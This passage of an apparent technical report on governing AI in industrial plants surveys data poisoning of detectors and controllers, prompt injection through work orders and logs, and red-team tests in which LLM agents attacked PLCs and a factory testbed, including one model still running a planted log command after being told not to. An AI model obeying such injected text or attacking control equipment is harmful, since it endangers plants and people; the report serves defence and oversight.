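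How many attacks these rules catch depends on where the plant has meters. On recorded SWaT data, Nijsse and colleagues detected 12 of 35 attacks with five physical rules and 20 with nine. On a boiler and steam turbine testbed, their program found only three weak balances and no usable link between equipment status and flow. Mass-balance checks take few resources and are worth having for tanks and pipes, but even there the nine rules missed 15 attacks.

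### Poisoned training data

Poisoning means altering training data so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. Exporting data carelessly can do similar damage. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) trained 11 kinds of anomaly detector on supposedly normal SWaT data with recordings of attacks mixed in. In a real plant, missing labels or badly aligned event times could cause attack data to be included in the normal training data by mistake.

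The study scored the detectors with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that were genuine with the share of attack samples caught. The best detector on clean data, a neural network that examines sequences of readings, scored 0.881. Adding attack samples equal to 1% of the training data cut its score to about 0.440. Principal component analysis, a much simpler statistical method, started at 0.813 and lost at most 0.045 in any test, even with 10% contamination. The detector with the best clean score would therefore have been the wrong choice for a plant that doubted its training data. The experiment used clean data to set alarm thresholds, so the detectors could do worse at a plant where errors affect all the records.

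These were detectors, but poisoned data can also corrupt a controller. Digge and colleagues consider an attacker who can alter stored measurements without knowing the plant's equations or how the engineers will design the controller. With one variable, the plant is:

x′ = ax + bu

In a process that follows x′ = ax + bu, x is the deviation from target, x′ is the deviation one step later and u is the control action. The attacker changes the records so that a appears to be 2 lower than it is. An engineer then chooses a rule u = Kx that puts the apparent multiplier, a − 2 + bK, between −1 and 1, so that deviations should shrink. The real multiplier, a + bK, is 2 higher, so it lies between 1 and 3 and every deviation grows.

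Digge and colleagues prove the result for linear systems with any number of variables and demonstrate it on a simulated batch reactor. In the simulation, the false measurements move far from the true ones within a few steps. An engineer who plotted the data or compared it with the sensors' physical range would have a good chance of noticing, although Digge and colleagues call the falsified records difficult to detect.

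*Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a stealthier attacker who knows the plant model and the defender's statistical test. The attacker mixes the measurements in a fixed way that leaves the test's anomaly score unchanged for any data. In simulation, deviations under the resulting controller eventually grew about 2.7-fold per step, while the score stayed almost exactly zero. An earlier method altered the data by a comparable amount, did less damage and produced a score above 22,000. The proof assumes that the designer has no prior knowledge of how the inputs affect the plant. Engineers usually know at least which way a valve acts, so comparing the trained model with that knowledge might catch some of these attacks.

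Physical rules can also screen training data. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues simulated an attacker who poisoned 10% of the historian records used to retrain their model, which approves or blocks changes to the plant's network settings. The attack led to approval of an unsafe change in 78.5% of trials without their checks on the model and in 12.1% with them. Nijsse and colleagues rejected any batch of data in which more than 1% of rows broke a physical rule. In their main experiment, three of ten simulated plants supplied poisoned data for a shared detector. The screen removed 78% of the resulting loss in detection of the targeted attacks (95% confidence interval 57% to 97%). Across three testbeds, it rejected none of 25 honest data sets.

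Genuine recordings spliced together in a false order passed a check for physically impossible data, because nearly every row was physically possible. Such checks also cannot reveal that someone has deleted the one week in which a pump failed. The plant needs an unaltered original of its historical data, a log of who changed or exported any of it, and a named person who approves the labels. It can then rebuild the training set and compare it with the one the vendor used.

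### Instructions hidden in text

An LLM agent also reads work orders, manuals and alarm messages. Prompt injection means placing text in such material so that the model treats it as an instruction. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) explains that this works because many applications combine the developer's instructions and outside documents into a single text, with no reliable boundary between them. The boundary is even harder to draw in industrial settings because many industrial documents are meant to give instructions. For example, the agents in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* follow written operating procedures.

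Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, tested five LLMs on six industrial document tasks, including writing maintenance work orders from sensor logs and technicians' notes. They hid instructions in the source documents or added them to the end of the prompt. The instructions were to ignore the task, omit or falsify information, break the required format or leak data. Of 3,000 attacks, 65.1% succeeded. The success rate was 57.0% for attacks in documents and 73.2% for those in the prompt.

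In the maintenance task, instructions to falsify information worked 97% of the time and instructions to omit it 27%. Models differed even more. Three small open models followed more than 80% of the injected instructions, OpenAI's GPT-4o 55.8% and a Claude Sonnet model from Anthropic 10.7%. Yet the Claude model accepted 45% of the falsifications and GPT-4o all of them. Watson and colleagues suggest that a false correction is less conspicuous than an order to ignore previous instructions because it looks like an ordinary request. The documents were synthetic, several of the models are old, and an attack counted as successful if a telltale piece of text appeared in the output, so the percentages don't show how often a current agent would move a valve in response. Susceptibility to plausible false facts is still a serious concern for maintenance, where notes that someone has replaced a sensor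 or changed a limit are routine.

Alarm text carries a similar risk. The closest test is from cloud computing. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) planted commands in the logs that LLM agents read to diagnose faults. Across eight models, the agents ran the planted command word for word in 0% to 86.2% of trials. When told not to carry out fixes, most models never ran the command, but one still did in 30% of trials. Microsoft's filter caught one of 32 attacks and Google's caught none, although the filters detected the same text outside a log. If the agent has a camera, an attacker may not need network access. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) considers instructions that a robot reads on printed notices and appliance labels.

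Since neither models nor filters reliably reject such text, the plant has to limit what the text can change. The agent should take measurements, equipment status and operating limits from the systems that hold them. If a work order gives a different figure, a person should resolve the discrepancy. Watson and colleagues likewise recommend cross-checking several sources. A separate program can also restrict the agent's choices. In *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems*, Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2026) let LLMs propose security measures for networked devices, but fixed code selected only from a catalogue of ten and rejected conflicting combinations. In tests with 500 and 1,000 decisions, no conflicting combination took effect. An attacker could still steer such a system towards a permitted but unsuitable choice, so the catalogue itself has to be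 safe. The Australian cyber agency, ASD's ACSC, and its partners say in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would exclude most control of hazardous equipment.

### Confidentiality and ownership of plant data

To be useful, an LLM agent needs many of the documents that an attacker would want. CISA and its partners list network diagrams, asset inventories, logic diagrams, schematics and safety information among the data with "enduring value". A company can change a stolen password in minutes, but a leaked drawing may remain accurate for decades because the company cannot move its pipes or replace all its controllers in response. The drawing could show an intruder which flow meter readings to falsify along with those of a level sensor, and help them build the plant model required for the attack that Tsuboi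 and colleagues describe.

A temperature or flow reading soon loses its operational value, but a long series of readings can reveal production volumes, recipes and working patterns. CISA and its partners warn that a model trained on such data may retain it in statistical form. The model's weights reproduce relationships in the records, such as the temperature at which a reactor makes a particular product. Someone with a copy of the model could recover that relationship by trying different inputs, even after the plant deleted the original records. Deletion clauses therefore need to cover trained models and backups as well as files.

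The contract should state where the vendor stores the data, including backups, and who can access it, including support staff abroad. CISA and its partners recommend a data usage policy that covers location, communication paths, encryption and storage. They also advise asking whether the product can run on site without a permanent connection to the vendor's cloud. The policy should also state whether the vendor may use the data to train models for other customers. Before agreeing to that, the plant should specify which data the vendor may use and who owns the result, because a vendor cannot easily remove one customer's influence from a shared model later.

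In the system described by Nijsse and colleagues, participants share model updates instead of raw readings. This keeps the records on site but prevents the other participants from inspecting them for poisoning. The system partly addresses this problem with a cryptographic proof that 32 randomly selected rows obey the physical rules. The proof takes about 12 seconds to produce and reveals none of the readings, but it does not show that the plant trained its model on the data it submitted for checking.

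CISA and its partners point out that a foreign-based company may have to follow its government's directions even against a customer's interests. This can still apply when the company stores the data in the customer's own country. Buyers therefore need to ask which governments could compel the vendor, its parent company or its cloud provider to hand over data. The safest arrangement for engineering diagrams and safety logic is for the vendor never to hold a readable copy.

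## Testing, approving and changing the model

Model governance is the set of rules for deciding what a model may do with a plant's data, even when that data is trustworthy, and for revisiting the decision whenever the model or the plant changes. Managers decide whether the job needs AI and name one owner who is accountable for it. Engineers record the model and everything that depends on it, then test it. The owner approves a stated scope of authority for the model, and staff monitor it in use. After any change, the model must be tested and approved again.

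### Whether to use AI, and who answers for it

CISA and its partners advise plants to check whether an established technology would do the job before they consider AI, and whether their staff could maintain an AI system. By the first check, AI would be worth considering for the column at Yokkaichi, but not for the water tank if the only aim were a steady level, because the one-line rule already provides that. A model that chooses the setpoint from forecast demand might be worth considering if it saved enough pumping energy to pay for the software and years of testing and monitoring.

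The agencies include a fictional business case for a model that predicts failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The company would count the model a success if downtime fell by 25%, maintenance costs fell by 15%, and overall equipment effectiveness rose by 10%. Setting these targets in advance makes it harder to claim success later on weaker results. But the only risk in the example is that staff replace equipment too early. The example sets no limit on missed failures, which are usually worse, especially if the plant has cut back inspections because staff trust the model. For an AI that moves valves, the business case should also cover the worst command the AI could send.

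Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper on AI in US critical infrastructure, that removing AI may later become difficult and prohibitively costly. In a single plant, this could happen when the operators who remember how to run a unit by hand retire, or when the company scraps the old controller. The business case should therefore estimate the cost of removing the AI after five years.

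CISA and its partners want senior leaders, technical experts, cybersecurity staff and vendors involved in governance, with clear roles to avoid confusion about responsibility after an incident. They can all advise, but one person should decide whether to approve the model, and the natural choice is the manager already responsible for the unit's safe operation. The data scientists who built the model and the vendor who sells it should not approve it, since both have reasons to want it in use. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, calls a model that process engineers never reviewed "a governance gap".

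### Recording the model and its dependencies

The owner can't judge the effect of a change without knowing what the model is connected to. CISA and its partners recommend an inventory of AI components and of any other components that rely on them. For the tank, the inventory would list the model's version, its training data, the code that converts units, the sensors the model reads and the PLC that receives its setpoint. It would also list the program that schedules the pumps from the model's demand forecast. That program is easy to forget because it belongs to another team and contains no AI, but a new model would change the pump schedule.

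An LLM agent needs a longer entry. The NIST draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) recommends listing models, agents, data, access keys and application programming interfaces (APIs, the connections through which programs call each other), along with their integrations and permissions. It also recommends keeping versions of prompts, thresholds and guardrail rules. Both recommendations appear in the draft's advice on using AI for cyber defence, so plant staff who read only the advice on securing their own AI would miss them.

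Megas and colleagues also point out that embedded AI can be hard to identify in purchased systems. A new controller may contain a model that nobody at the plant ordered, so purchasing staff need to ask about AI even when buying routine equipment such as a pump drive.

### The testing ladder

CISA and its partners recommend starting with simple tests on dedicated equipment, then testing on realistic systems outside production, and only then doing additional testing in the live plant. At each step, engineers replace a simulated part of the test with a real one.

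When the tank, its sensors and its controller are all software, engineers can simulate thousands of burst pipes and failed pumps overnight without spilling any water. But these tests cannot reveal errors in the simulator itself. For example, the simulated inlet valve might pass flow in proportion to its opening, while the real valve passes most of its flow in the first third of its travel. A model trained and tested in that simulator could pass every test and still overfill the real tank. Engineers should therefore test the model on a different simulator, or at least vary the simulated valve's behaviour widely. Replaying past records and running the model on live readings without giving it control, as ENEOS did, can expose some of the remaining errors.

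Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the same type of controller that the plant uses to a computer that simulates the tank. The computer generates the sensor signals and receives the valve commands. This can reveal faults in connections and timing. For example, the model may send 0.6 to mean 60%, while the PLC reads commands on a scale of 0 to 100 and opens the valve by 0.6%. A reply may also arrive after the PLC has timed out. CISA and its partners note that virtual controllers can speed up testing when engineers do not need to model physical effects. Even with a real PLC, the water is simulated, so the test cannot reveal that the plant's own valve sticks or that operators misunderstand the new screen.

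Limited production puts the model in charge of real equipment under restricted conditions, such as one tank during staffed day shifts. It shows how the model copes with the real valve and the real operators, but only in situations that happen to arise during the trial. If failures occur at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in a time T is:

e^(−λT)

This chance falls to 5% when λ is about 3/T. A controller that failed once every 12 days on average would therefore have about a 5% chance of getting through a 35-day trial, the length of the one at Yokkaichi, without a failure. A controller that failed once every 16 months on average would have about the same chance of running for four years without one. Showing with 95% confidence that a controller fails no more than once a decade on average would take 30 years without a failure, so a plant cannot rely on trials alone to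 protect people from a rare dangerous command.

The same arithmetic applies to an LLM agent that answers differently each time. If it handles one scenario correctly 60 times in a row, its true failure rate in that scenario could still be 5%. Engineers therefore need to repeat each important test many times.

Megas and colleagues caution that accuracy often does not fully reflect whether a model performs adequately. If a pump fails on 2 days in 1,000, a program that never predicts a failure is right 99.8% of the time but useless. A model that catches both failures but raises a false alarm on 2% of the other days is right only 98% of the time, and about one in 11 of its alarms is genuine. Whether that is acceptable depends on what an inspection costs and what a missed failure would do. The owner should set the pass mark before seeing the results.

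### Approving a stated scope

The approval should cover only what the tests covered. For the tank, it might read: "Version 3.2 may choose a level setpoint between 50% and 75% in closed loop, while outflow is between 1 and 3 m³ an hour and all meters report good data, until June 30. Otherwise it may only advise." These conditions define the operating envelope, the range of process states and commands within which the AI may act. If outflow rises to 4 m³ an hour, the model may still work well, but nobody has tested it at that rate.

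The expiry date forces a review even if nobody has noticed a change. The approval should also include a cryptographic hash of the model file, a short value computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it. The plant's software can check the file against this hash before it lets the model start.

Any operator may reduce the AI's authority at once, but only the owner may restore or increase it. This rule avoids many arguments on night shifts.

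### Treating AI changes as plant changes

Hazardous plants have a process called management of change. Before a crew replaces a valve with a different type or an engineer edits an interlock, someone describes the change, others assess the hazards, and a responsible person approves it. The staff then update the drawings and train the operators. CISA and its partners suggest putting the recommendations of advisory AI through the plant's existing change process. Changes to the AI itself should go through the same process, even if they look like office work.

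Retraining a model may reduce its average error from 1.0 to 0.8 points but raise its error near the high-level alarm from 2 points to 6, because the new training data contained fewer upsets. Editing a prompt can matter just as much. If someone adds "minimise pumping cost" to an agent's instructions, the agent may start letting the tank run low before the morning peak. The edit takes seconds and needs no engineering software, so it can easily escape review.

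A new tool changes what the agent can do, even if the model and prompt stay the same. Permission to write setpoints obviously increases the agent's authority. Even permission to read maintenance notes adds risk, because the notes could contain a prompt injection. A vendor update can change the model, prompt, tools and permissions all at once. Physical changes to the plant matter too. For example, the larger inlet valve described earlier makes the model wrong even though nobody has changed the model.

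Megas and colleagues explain that a desk review is not enough because it may be impossible to predict the effect of a change to a model without making the change and testing the result. They advise using version control to record any change to hardware, software, settings or training data. Fixing a typo does not always require a six-month trial, but every edit should at least trigger the full set of automated tests, with further steps if the results differ.

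CISA and its partners also recommend continuously updating models with new plant data, and ISACA advises retraining on a set schedule. Both are hard to combine with careful approval. If a plant needs six weeks to test a new version, monthly retraining will produce the next version before the tests are finished. For a controller with authority over valves, retraining makes more sense when monitoring or a plant change shows a need for it. Delaying an urgent security update is also risky, so the plant can install it at once and keep the AI in advisory mode until the tests are complete.

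### When a vendor replaces the model

Suppose the tank's setpoint comes from an LLM that a vendor runs in the cloud. Every hour, the plant's software sends the latest readings to a fixed address and receives a setpoint and a short reason for it. The vendor then replaces the model with a newer one that scores better on the vendor's benchmarks. The address, login and reply format stay the same, so the change triggers no error at the plant.

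At 2 a.m., the demand forecast is missing. In testing, the old model kept the previous setpoint when a forecast was missing, which would mean 60% here. The new model estimates the demand and returns 74%. Nobody at the plant has tested this behaviour, but the night shift is relying on it. The PLC accepts the new setpoint because it is within the approved range. The tank has not overflowed, but it now has 6 percentage points of room below its high-level alarm instead of 20.

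The plant could have caught the replacement in several ways. The contract could require the vendor to keep the approved version available under its own name and give 90 days' notice before retiring it. The plant's software could check the version number in each reply. Since a vendor might change the model without changing the number, the software could also send 50 stored cases every morning and compare the answers with those from the approval tests. If at least 48 answers normally fall within one point of the originals and only 39 do on Wednesday, the software should end closed-loop control. Some of the stored cases need to have missing readings, or the comparison might not detect this change.

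The owner then opens a change request. Engineers repeat the simulations and hardware tests, and operators review the new model's advice for several weeks. Meanwhile, the plant uses the old version if it is still available and fallback control otherwise. If the new model turns out to be better, the owner approves it for the tasks it has passed.

Megas and colleagues recommend tested backups of validated models, clean training data and configuration files. A plant cannot back up a cloud model whose weights it never receives, so the vendor has to promise to keep the old version. Megas and colleagues also observe that earlier versions may share a newly discovered flaw, such as vulnerability to the same malicious input, so restoring one does not always help.

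### Detecting drift

Ageing equipment can cause drift even if nobody changes anything. ISACA warns that the model's recommendations may then be confident but wrong. Engineers can detect drift with a control chart, a long-established tool in factory quality control that distinguishes ordinary variation from a lasting change.

The choice of what to chart matters when the equipment is under automatic control. If scale narrows the tank's inlet pipe, the PLC opens the valve further and the level stays close to its setpoint. A chart of level errors might show almost nothing. The flow at a given valve opening does fall, so engineers should compare the inflow the model predicts with the inflow a meter measures:

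error = predicted inflow − measured inflow

Assume that during the approval trial these hourly errors averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points of full flow. The simplest chart flags any error more than three standard deviations from zero, here 1.5 points. It is good at catching sudden faults but slow to catch a small, steady shift. A running average that gives more weight to recent errors works better:

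z = 0.2 × latest error + 0.8 × previous z

The average varies less than the individual errors. For independent errors, its standard deviation settles at 0.5 × √(0.2/1.8), or about 0.17. The plant could warn the owner at two of these standard deviations (0.33) and withdraw closed-loop authority at three (0.50). In this example, scale begins to affect the flow at the third reading:

| Hour | Error | z | Response |
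|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.04 | None |
| 2 | −0.4 | −0.05 | None |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.14 | None |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.23 | None |
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.41 | Warn the owner |
| 6 | 0.7 | 0.47 | Warning continues |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.55 | Withdraw closed-loop authority |

No single error reached 1.5 points, so the simplest chart would not have raised an alarm. With independent, normally distributed errors, a model that is working properly would still cross the 0.50 line and raise a false alarm about once in 560 readings, or roughly every three weeks. Real errors an hour apart tend to be similar, which makes false alarms more frequent, so engineers should set the limits using data from the plant. If the fallback control is safe and costs little to use, withdrawing the model unnecessarily every few weeks may be tolerable.

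The chart can show that the errors have changed, but not how large an error the process can tolerate. The owner should also set a fixed limit based on the equipment, for instance by withdrawing the AI's authority after any single error above 3 points. Authority should not return automatically when z falls, because the AI could then gain and lose control repeatedly. Before it is restored, an engineer has to find out whether the pipe, the meter or the model is at fault.

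Some predictions can't be checked quickly, such as a forecast that a generator will fail in 30 days. As an example of how to monitor such a system, CISA and its partners describe applying statistical process control to the predicted values to find outliers. This method may miss a model that is consistently wrong.

For an LLM agent in approval mode, the plant can chart how often operators reject its proposals. If they normally reject 5%, the upper limit for a batch of 100 proposals, set three standard deviations above that rate, is about 11.5%, so 12 rejections should prompt an investigation. Megas and colleagues also treat frequent human overrides as feedback worth analysing. A low rejection rate is weaker evidence about the agent, because operators may have stopped reading the proposals.

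### What to require of vendors

Many of these checks depend on information and controls that only the vendor can provide, and a plant has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. CISA and its partners advise requiring a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists a product's components, along with details of how the product uses AI and where its models run. They say the minimum contents of an SBOM are the same for AI as for other software, so a buyer who wants the model's version, the underlying model it was built from and a description of its training data should ask for them specifically.

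Vendors usually tell customers about security vulnerabilities. The agencies want AI vendors to also disclose any indication that their product can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. This covers cases with no attacker and no conventional software bug, such as a model that misreads missing data at another customer's plant. The agencies set no deadline for this disclosure, so the contract should. Their list of vendor requirements doesn't include advance notice before a model is replaced. Such notice would have prevented the surprise at the tank.

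Some industrial devices come with AI that may need an internet connection. A product whose AI runs on site gives the plant more control over when the model changes and keeps working when the connection fails. The buyer can test whether it works offline by unplugging the network cable during acceptance trials. CISA and its partners also recommend specifying when operators can turn AI features off and giving operators control over doing so. Engineers should check that the device still works normally with those features off, and that an update does not turn them back on.

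A small water utility may not be able to get these terms from a large cloud company. It can still buy the product for advice, but without notice of changes or a stable version, it has no sound basis for approving the product for closed-loop control.

### Records that can reconstruct a decision

After an incident, investigators need to know what the AI received, what it produced and what the equipment did. CISA and its partners ask for logs of timestamps, inputs and outputs, under an AI identity distinct from those of people and other machines. For the 2 a.m. decision at the tank, a sufficient record might look like this:

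| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Time and identity | 02:00:07, the AI's own account |
| Versions | Model, prompt, settings and tools, with the approved versions alongside |
| Inputs | Level 58%, outflow 1.8 m³/h, demand forecast missing, each with its time and quality status |
| Output | Level setpoint of 74% |
| Checks | Within the approved range of 50–75%; passed |
| Human decision | None; closed loop |
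| Command and result | PLC accepted 74% at 02:00:08; level reached 74% at 02:19 |

An investigator could see at once that the forecast was missing and, if the vendor reported the version honestly, that the model version had changed. The investigator could learn neither fact from a log containing only "setpoint changed to 74%".

For an LLM agent, the record also has to contain the full prompt, the documents it read and the result of every tool call. A link to a work order is not enough, because someone may edit the work order later. Megas and colleagues recommend logging the settings used when the model runs and whether each response complied with policy. They also discuss protecting the logs from tampering. The AI's account should not have permission to change or delete the logs.

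Engineers can often confirm a frozen controller's decision by running it again on the same inputs. This may not work with an LLM, and it is impossible once the vendor has retired that version of the model, which leaves the original record as the only evidence of what happened.

### The two NIST profiles

NIST's Cyber AI Profile applies the agency's Cybersecurity Framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. Its main contribution to model governance is to extend familiar security controls to models, prompts, training data and settings. It also proposes specific steps after an AI incident, including reducing the model's access and restoring a validated version. But it covers only cybersecurity, so a plant could follow all of it and still run an untampered model that overfills a tank.

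The profile is unfinished. Megas and colleagues published the preliminary draft on December 16, 2025, and took comments until January 30, 2026. NIST planned to release an initial public draft during 2026 but does not appear to have done so by early December.

The planned Critical Infrastructure Profile will apply NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and is closer to the problems of a control room. The concept note for the profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), proposes guidance on rigorous testing, deterministic behaviour, fail-safe operation and older equipment. Sheh and Stanley want to help operators turn their needs into requirements that suppliers can act on. Their examples include AI bills of materials and monitoring for conditions outside the "verified regions of validity". Such monitoring would support approving a model only for the conditions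 in which it was tested.

So far NIST has published only the profile's concept note, dated April 7, 2026. On its *Concept Note* page, NIST invites operators and suppliers to join a group that will comment on the work. NIST's main page on AI, *Super intelligence*, still listed the profile as a concept note after an update on September 30. The note contains no test procedures or pass marks. The profile will also have to explain what deterministic behaviour is meant to achieve, because a frozen model that produces the same unsafe setpoint whenever a forecast is missing is still deterministic.

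## Identities, permissions and network routes

In the tank example, the owner approved version 3.2 of a model to choose a level setpoint between 50% and 75%. That approval protects the tank only if no unapproved program can send the PLC a setpoint and version 3.2 can send it only what the owner approved. The plant enforces both conditions through authentication, which verifies who sent a message, and authorisation, which checks whether that sender is allowed to take the requested action.

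### One command from the AI to the PLC

Suppose an LLM agent in a vendor's cloud calculates that the setpoint should rise from 60% to 65%. It sends a request to a broker, a server that holds outside requests until the control system collects them. The broker sits in a demilitarised zone (DMZ), a buffer network between the office network and the control systems. Inside the control network, the request is collected by a command gate, software separate from the AI that checks each command and passes, trims or rejects it. The gate then writes the new setpoint to the DCS, which sends it to the PLC.

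| Connection | Authentication | Authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Agent to broker | Each proves its identity with its own key | May this agent request a change to this setpoint? |
| Broker to command gate | Each proves its identity with its own key | Is this model version approved, is the AI in closed loop, and is the request still in date? |
| Command gate to DCS | The gate signs in with its own account | May this account write to this data point? |
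| DCS to PLC | Often none | Often none |

In approval mode, the operator must also accept the command. The software should tie the acceptance to the exact data point, value and time. Otherwise, someone who had taken over the broker could change the value from 65% to 95% after the operator accepted it.

Each program in the chain authenticates only its neighbour. The DCS can verify that the command came from the gate, but it can't identify which agent requested it, or on whose behalf, unless every earlier program passes that information along.

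### Why a PLC may accept a forged command

Modbus, a widely used industrial protocol from 1979, shows why the last row of the table is often empty. A Modbus write request contains a device number, an operation code, a memory address and the new value. A PLC that receives a well-formed request carries it out. No field identifies the sender, so a request from an intruder's laptop can look exactly like one from the DCS. Most OT networks operate without authentication or encryption, according to *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a guide CISA published with the FBI and the US Departments of War, Energy and State.

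A digital signature or a similar code can fill the gap. In a simple version, the sender and the PLC share a secret key, and the sender attaches a short code to each message:

code = f(key, message, counter)

The PLC repeats the calculation and rejects the message if its result differs. Someone without the key can't produce the right code. The counter rises with every message, so the PLC can also reject a genuine command that an intruder has recorded and sent again. Modbus and several other protocols have secure versions, but CISA notes that plants often leave these features off to simplify integration or keep older equipment working.

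The guide prioritizes signing messages over encrypting them. An intruder who can read "set level to 65%" does much less harm than one who can forge it, and encryption can add delay. The guide also argues that an expired certificate doesn't have to stop operations if the messages remain readable. This is true only if the receiver still accepts messages whose certificate has expired, so engineers have to decide in advance whether to risk accepting a forged command or losing a real one.

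If a PLC cannot check signatures, CISA recommends sending its traffic through an encrypted tunnel that ends at a gateway. The cable between the gateway and the PLC still carries unsigned commands, so both devices should be in the same locked cabinet. Signatures do not show whether a command is sensible, so if a prompt injection causes the agent to request the wrong setpoint, the request will still have a valid signature.

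*PLCBench* measures what an AI attacker can do once it can reach a controller. The researchers connected four commercial PLCs from different manufacturers to four simulated processes, including a single tank, a heater and four linked tanks. Each LLM agent received the PLC's network address, a description of the process and a harmful objective, such as holding the tank above 85%. It had to work out how to communicate with the controller and which values mattered, within 100 actions and one hour. An attempt succeeded only if an independent record showed the process in the harmful state for 30 consecutive seconds.

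Five models made three attempts at each of the 16 combinations of PLC and process, for 240 attempts in all. They succeeded in 75, or 31%, with very large differences between models:

| Model | Successes in 48 attempts | Combinations with at least one success, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 38 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 | 10 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 | 4 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 3 |

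In its successful attempts, GPT-5.5 needed a median of 38 actions.

In 142 of the attempts, the agent obtained a valid reading from the PLC, and in 141 of those the PLC, as the researchers had set it up, then accepted a write. A plant that wants to give its own AI read-only access to a PLC set up this way has to enforce the restriction elsewhere, such as in a gateway that discards write requests.

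Agents obtained a reading in 118 of 120 attempts on two of the PLCs, but in only 24 of 120 on the other two. The study cannot separate the effect of the protocol from other differences between the controllers. GPT-5.5 succeeded on the harder pair in 16 of 24 attempts, so a plant should not rely on an unfamiliar interface to keep intruders out.

In 62 attempts, the agent changed a value that the control loop used but could not keep the process in the harmful state, because the controller and its protective logic kept counteracting the change. In a further comparison, agents that could see more of the process succeeded with 64.0% of such writes, compared with 44.2% for agents with a narrower view. Restricting who can read live plant data therefore probably also hinders an attacker.

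The agent could already reach the PLC when each attempt began, so the attempts do not measure how well firewalls would have kept it out. The tests used simulated physical processes and only one unit of each type of PLC. Developers have since released stronger models, so an attacker today may well succeed more often than the agent did.

### Zones, conduits and security levels

When a PLC accepts any well-formed command, its protection depends on which machines can reach it. The main international standards for controlling that access are the ISA/IEC 62443 series, from the International Society of Automation and the International Electrotechnical Commission. They divide a plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same security requirements. They also group the communication links between zones into conduits, each with its own requirements and controls, such as a firewall.

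Zones do not have to match the Purdue levels. Two tanks' PLCs are both at Level 1, but a plant can place them in separate zones so that an intruder at one tank cannot reach the other. A sensible layout for the tank's AI would put the agent, the broker, the control system and the SIS in four separate zones. A conduit would carry setpoint requests from the broker to the control zone, and no conduit would connect the agent to the SIS.

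The plant then gives each zone and conduit a target security level, according to the kind of attacker it should withstand:

| Security level | What the zone or conduit should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse |
| 2 | A deliberate attack with simple means, few resources and general skills |
| 3 | A deliberate attack with sophisticated means, moderate resources and skills specific to industrial control |
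| 4 | The same as level 3, but with extensive resources and high motivation |

The standards separate this target from the level a product can support and the level the installed system achieves. A PLC capable of level 2 achieves less if nobody has changed its default password. A zone can also have different targets for different kinds of requirement, such as a high one for access control and a low one for confidentiality. Despite the similar name, a security level is unrelated to a safety integrity level (SIL), which limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously.

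An AI that can write to a zone affects that zone's security. If the control zone has a target security level of 3 and the AI runs on a server that achieves only level 1, the server becomes the easiest way into the zone.

The boundary between levels 2 and 3 depends partly on industrial control skills being scarce. Tests by Booz Allen, a US government contractor that sells cybersecurity services, suggest that AI is making these skills less scarce. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the company had frontier models attack an isolated copy of a manufacturing plant in its laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia. The copy had hundreds of office and OT devices, including real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm, arranged in the layered zones of a working factory. The testers told the models the subnet boundaries but gave them no engineering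 documents or guidance on OT.

The models achieved all eight objectives, and in the last a model took control of the arm and moved it. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer perimeter to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. The rules required the models to wait for human approval before any physical action. Firewalls, segmentation and endpoint tools slowed the models or flagged unusual activity. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and a local setting once blocked a remote motor start. But the models often found another method or route.

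Eight out of eight is a count of objectives, not a success rate over repeated attempts, and 16 minutes is the time of a single run. A laboratory copy may also be easier or harder to attack than a given plant. Even so, the tests give a plant good reason to reconsider a level 2 target that it chose because few people knew how to attack its equipment, since an attacker with little money may now be able to get that knowledge from a model.

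According to Pogorelec, the models mostly used the devices' own protocols and default passwords. That strengthens the case for two old requirements, authenticating commands and replacing default passwords, over any defence aimed specifically at AI. If an analyst reads a firewall alert half an hour after it is raised, a model as fast as the one in the quickest run will already have reached the controllers. The plant therefore needs some automatic responses, such as cutting a remote connection. Local settings that a remote user cannot change also deserve more attention, because one stopped the motor from starting.

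### What the zero trust guide adds

In a conventional plant network, a machine inside a zone can usually communicate with everything else there. Under zero trust, each request must instead be justified by the sender's identity and circumstances, and designers assume that an intruder is already inside. Nozomi Networks' *Zero Trust in OT* mentions an August 2024 paper in which the International Society of Automation showed how the 62443 standards could serve zero trust goals. The April 2026 guide applies to OT generally, but several of its recommendations are useful for an AI that sends commands.

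CISA recommends dividing networks more finely, down to read and write permissions for individual data points in a PLC. For the tank's agent, these might be:

| Item | Agent's permission |
|---|---|
| Level, inflow and outflow | Read |
| Level setpoint | Read, and request a change through the gate |
| High-level alarm threshold | Read |
| Interlock settings and PLC program | None |
| SIS | None |
| The agent's own permissions and logs | None |

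Least privilege means giving each user only the access that the job requires. If an older PLC cannot enforce these permissions, the gateway in front of it must enforce them.

The guide also advises against connecting the identity systems of the office and the plant. If both use the same directory of accounts, someone who steals an office administrator's password may be able to sign in to the control system, or create an account there for a fake AI agent. With separate directories, the vendor's agent needs an account from the plant's OT staff.

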